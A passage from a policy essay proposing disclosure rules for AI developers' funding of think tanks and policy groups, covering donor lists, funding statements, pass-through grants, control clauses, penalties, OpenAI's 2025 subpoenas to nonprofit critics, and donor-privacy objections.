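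Shareholders can ask for such a list without waiting for a law. Investors in many large American companies have proposed resolutions to request reports on lobbying, including payments to trade associations. These resolutions are usually advisory, so a board can ignore one even if it passes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and could defeat one on his own.

### Donor lists from policy organisations

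A developer's list can be wrong or incomplete, and only the recipient's records can show the error. A rule could require policy organisations with an income above, say, $1 million a year to name every company or grant-making institution that paid them more than $10,000 in the year.

A bill in Congress has much of the wording needed for a rule on developer funding. The *Think Tank and Nonprofit Foreign Influence Disclosure Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would require charities to report any foreign government or political party that gave them more than $10,000 in a year. The Treasury would publish the names and totals in a searchable database. Lance Gooden, a Republican from Texas, had introduced the bill several times before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lance Gooden sponsors bill demanding transparency in think tanks funded by China*.

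The bill would not reveal a gift from OpenAI or Meta. A version for AI would have to cover funding from companies as well as governments, and replace "contributions and gifts" with payments of any kind to include research contracts. It would also need its own filing date, since the bill relies on the annual tax return.

Another House bill from 2025, the *Putting Trust in Transparency Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would apply to donations from American companies. It would make public the names and partial addresses of contributors to nonprofits that receive federal funding. A think tank with a federal research contract might have to reveal a developer's grant. But it could avoid the law by giving up federal money, and the law would also identify private individuals who donate.

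The threshold for listing a donor should be a fixed amount of money, whatever the organisation's size. The European Union's register uses a 10% test, which lets the biggest think tanks leave out very large gifts. A developer could still spread money among many groups too small to have to file, but those payments would appear on the developer's own list.

### A funding statement on every paper

Few people will search a database before using a think tank's paper. A statement on the first page would name each company with a financial interest in the subject that had paid for the work or given the organisation more than $10,000 in the past 36 months. It would list the amounts and show beside each author's name whether the author works for such a company or owns shares in it. The same statement would appear on testimony and responses to government consultations.

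A disclosure rule has to cover general grants as well as grants for a particular paper, because an organisation can pay the author from general funds. The 36-month window matches the House's rule for witnesses and is close to the three to five years the leading scientific journals use.

Authors are poor judges of whether their own ties matter. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found several papers that disclosed industry funding and also declared no competing interests. A form should therefore ask about facts, such as "Has an AI developer paid you or your employer since December 2023?", and require an answer even if it is no. The 2024 article on AI policy that Casper and colleagues criticised had a general note about "unlisted affiliations", which would not have answered that question.

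Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to ask for disclosures several times before publication, retract papers whose authors fail to make them and share a database of authors' interests. Think tanks publish most of their own papers, so journal editors cannot retract those papers. A congressional committee, however, could refuse to hear a witness who had not completed a funding disclosure form. A federal agency generally has to consider comments on its proposed rules, but it could label a published comment "funding not stated".

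A rule about what a think tank prints on its own papers would be harder to defend in court, but journalists could reveal some of this funding without any law. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journalists should routinely ask scientists about industry funding, and reporters could ask think-tank experts the same question.

### Money that passes through other organisations

If a developer funds a charity that funds a think tank, the developer's list of grants and the think tank's list of donors may both omit the tie between them. A look-through rule would require disclosure of the original source. Which funding it covers would depend on how it defines that source.

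Medicine's rules cover payments that a company "requires, instructs, directs, or otherwise causes" someone else to make. This wording would probably have covered ExxonMobil's 2004 request that Atlas support a French think tank. It is less clear whether it covers grants from a donor-advised fund, because legally the donor only recommends them. An AI law should state that it covers grants a company recommends.

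A company could try to avoid the rule by not asking where its money goes. Medicine's rules address this by treating a company as knowing a fact if it deliberately avoids learning it or recklessly disregards it.

A developer may give money to a trade association and let the association choose which policy organisations to fund. Suppose it pays $1 million in dues to an association with an income of $20 million, and the association gives a think tank $1 million. The developer supplied 5% of the association's income, so its share of the grant is $50,000. If the association had to name only members who supplied at least 10% of its income, the developer would be left out. A requirement to name every member whose share of the grant exceeded $10,000 would include the developer, perhaps with dozens of others who had never heard of the think tank.

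Gooden's bill is broader still for money from certain countries, including China, because it covers any entity that such a country finances "in whole or in part". A similar rule for AI funding would treat a foundation that got 1% of its income from Google the same as one that got all of it. Naming each source of more than 10% of income, with its percentage, would give readers more information.

The developer should have to report the grants it directs, and the intermediary should have to name the developer to the think tank in writing. A charity that runs donor-advised funds would then identify the developer without exposing its other donors.

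### Terms that give a funder control

The survey by Barrios and colleagues suggests that readers need to know about more than the payment. Funders and recipients should have to publish any term that lets the funder:

- choose or approve the question, the method or the authors
- see the work before publication, or change, delay or stop it
- own the results or restrict access to the data
- forbid the recipient to name the funder
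- end the funding because of what the work finds

A narrower rule about vetoes would miss much of the control technology companies have had over research. Every experimental design in Meta's study of the 2020 election with outside academics needed the company's approval, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. The project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". In a newer project, four laboratories are getting data on teenagers' use of Meta's platforms but are not allowed to ask for the content the teenagers saw. Even if the laboratories could publish freely, they would be unable to study a likely cause of harm.

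The rule should cover agreements that involve no payment, such as access to an unreleased model, because the terms of access can affect what researchers publish as much as a grant can. X, for example, told some researchers to delete the X data they had used or pay $42,000 a month.

Companies will object that contracts contain trade secrets, and some AI testing involves information that could help an attacker. Publishing only the relevant clauses would meet most of these concerns. A developer could keep the right to remove dangerous technical details, but readers would know it had that right. The law could also make any promise to hide a funder's name unenforceable. Epoch would then not have needed OpenAI's permission to name it as a funder in November 2024.

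### Penalties and corrections

A drug company that fails to report a payment can be fined $1,000 to $10,000, or $10,000 to $100,000 if it did so knowingly. eCFR's *§ 403.912 Penalties for failure to report* caps the yearly total at $150,000 for ordinary failures and $1 million for knowing ones, before adjustments for inflation.

Those caps would do little to deter an AI developer. A developer that knowingly hid 50 grants of $1 million each would pay at most $1 million, or 2% of the hidden amount. A fine of up to twice the hidden amount, with no annual cap, would be a stronger deterrent. Fines for honest mistakes that a company corrects quickly should be small or zero, so that staff have no reason to leave mistakes uncorrected.

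Enforcement also depends on staff and budgets. In fiscal 2025, CMS sent nine letters warning of possible fines, completed four audits and fined nobody. Its staff also contacted 1,211 companies about compliance, which led to corrections or updates to 2,170 records. The lack of fines may mean that most companies comply or that CMS rarely catches those that don't. With some 1,800 companies reporting, four audits are too few to tell which.

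The auditors need access to private records. Drug companies must keep their contracts and other records for five years after publication and show them to federal inspectors. An AI law would need to impose the same duty, because auditors could not find a grant in public records if both sides had left it out.

Whoever enforces the disclosure rules should have no power over AI products. If the agency that approved new models also policed funding, both developers and critics could suspect it of favouritism. The congressional offices that collect lobbying reports could receive the funding lists, and the Justice Department could pursue serious violations.

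An AI funding database should show which records have been changed or deleted. The medical database Open Payments labels each record as new, changed or unchanged, and publishes a file of deleted records, though without names. Google removed groups from its voluntary list in 2025 with no such record. Open Payments is slow to publish late reports. If a company reported a January 2025 payment after March 31, 2026, the payment would miss both the June 2026 publication and the update in early 2027. An AI database should publish late entries at once and mark them as late.

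### What the rules would reveal about $1 million

Under present law, only a corporate foundation has to reveal that a think tank's $1 million came from a developer. The table shows how the new rules would apply to all six routes.

| Route | Developer's list | Think tank's list and funding statements | What could stay dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company grant | Names the think tank | Name the developer | Nothing |
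| Corporate foundation | Names the think tank, if the definition of control covers the foundation | Name the foundation | Nothing, if the definition is broad enough |
| Donor-advised fund | Names the think tank, if a recommendation counts as direction | Name the charity, and the developer if there is a look-through rule | The developer, if the law ignores recommendations |
| Trade association or 501(c)(4) | Names the association or group, and the think tank if the developer directed the grant | Name the association or group, and the developer if it directed the grant or supplied over 10% of the money | Smaller contributors who left the choice to the association or group |
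| Research contract or free computing | Names the think tank | Name the developer, if fees and gifts in kind count | The value of access that has no price |
| Personal gift from a founder or employee | Does not include it | Do not include it, unless the law covers individuals | The whole gift |

Disclosing contract terms would show what control the $1 million had bought, though it would not by itself expose a hidden payment. Penalties would matter most for company grants and research contracts, because everyone who knows about the payment may want to keep it secret.

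Personal gifts are the largest remaining gap. The law could require a developer's directors, senior executives and owners of 5% or more to report gifts above $100,000 to policy organisations. This would cover many of the people with most to gain from AI policy, but not an engineer who gives $2,000 to a favourite charity. It would also leave out 50 employees who each gave $20,000 in shares, though if the company matched their gifts, it would have to list its own $1 million.

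No list would show promises of future money or grants that a developer refused to make. A reader could learn that a developer had paid five opponents of a safety rule, but not that it had turned down five supporters.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to demand funding information from nonprofits that had criticised it. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, had sued to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits in that case, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

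One was The Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025) reported that OpenAI wanted to know all the group's funding sources, with dates and amounts. OpenAI also wanted documents about its own structure, including confidential conversations with former employees. Johnston said he would not have minded a question about Musk. He pointed out that his group's tax form showed income of less than $75,000, so any funding from Musk would have been small.

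Encode, a nonprofit with a staff of three, had worked on SB 53. OpenAI asked it for communications about the law and its possible effect on the company. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that Musk did not fund Encode and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. In a post reprinted in the newsletter article *OpenAI #15* (thezvi), he conceded that a request about Encode's funders and its contacts with Musk might have been in good faith if OpenAI had stopped there.

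OpenAI says it was defending itself. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the company's restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he said the subpoenas were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. In a later post that Field describes, Kwon said OpenAI had subpoenaed the other nonprofits because they also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, also said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

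The suspicion had a precedent in Oracle, which had secretly paid a watchdog that criticised Google while the two companies were in court. But OpenAI demanded far more than evidence of whether Musk had paid. A request for lobbying messages about SB 53 could reveal an opponent's strategy and allies even if Musk had given no money. In August the judge said the court was reconsidering an earlier decision that had let OpenAI seek such evidence, "having seen the scope" of its requests.

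The demands were also costly. Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston avoided handing over everything, but every insurer he approached for legal cover turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute.

General disclosure rules would have let OpenAI answer its reasonable question with much less burden. Musk's company would have had to list its grants, and Musk would have had to report his own large gifts if the law covered owners, so OpenAI could have checked those lists for Encode. Encode and The Midas Project would not have had to hand over drafts, messages or the names of unrelated donors. Under the same rules, OpenAI would have had to list its payments to the child-safety coalition.

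### The case for donor privacy

Groups that defend anonymous giving argue that disclosure discourages donors. In April 2026 the Supreme Court agreed in a case about First Choice, a faith-based group that runs pregnancy centres, after New Jersey subpoenaed information about its donors. According to *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026), the justices unanimously held that the subpoena burdened the group's freedom of association before any court had enforced it, because it would deter donors.

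In *9-0 Supreme Court Again Recognizes Disclosure Harms the Freedom of Association* (2026), the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which won the 2021 case against California, welcomed the decision. The ruling is narrower than that title suggests. According to Deseret News (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the court was deciding only whether First Choice's lawsuit could proceed. Still, the ruling should make it easier for a nonprofit to bring an early challenge to a demand for donors' names.

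A law that binds only companies would avoid the worst of this problem, because a think tank's individual supporters would stay anonymous. But it would still give an official who disliked a developer a list of its grantees.

Officials do target groups whose views they oppose. West Virginia's attorney general, who had publicly condemned two environmental groups' advocacy, subpoenaed ten years of their files. He also asked who funded them and how much each funder gave, but later withdrew those questions. A federal judge blocked the subpoenas for 14 days in October 2026, Reason reported in *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026). One of the groups, the West Virginia Rivers Coalition, has 15 staff and does not publish its funders' names.

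Automatic rules leave less room for such abuse than subpoenas, because everyone above the threshold files the same form on the same day and no official chooses the target. But an official can still enforce a neutral rule selectively, or use the published names to decide whom to investigate next. The law should limit auditors to records of payments and their terms, and let an organisation contest a wider demand before it hands anything over.

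Cost is a stronger objection to donor lists than to developers' lists, which would cost recipients almost nothing because checking the entries would be voluntary. If filing a donor list took $15,000 of staff and legal time, it would take a fifth of a $75,000 budget but only 0.1% of a $15 million one. The *Foreign Registration Obligations for Nonprofit Transparency Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a Senate bill, would treat some nonprofits with money from certain countries as foreign agents. *Congress Weighs Foreign Agent Disclosure and Registration Bills* (Inside Political Law, 2025) notes that even trivial gifts appeared to trigger registration under a bill of this kind, so large charities might have to check donors around the world. An income threshold of $1 million for donor lists would exempt the smallest groups.

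A disclosure law that covered only companies would also help their best-funded critics. Readers would see that Google had paid a think tank that opposed a safety bill, but might not see that a philanthropy had paid the bill's supporters. Some philanthropies publish their grants, and private foundations must list theirs on tax forms, but the law does not require all funders to report on the same schedule or in the same detail.

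Extending the duty to every institution that spends more than $1 million a year on AI policy organisations would remove most of that advantage. Coefficient Giving, trade associations and foundations would file the same kind of list as Meta. The wider law would face more legal challenges, because some of those institutions exist to promote a cause. But it would still exempt ordinary donors, and a congressional aide could compare the money behind both sides of a bill.
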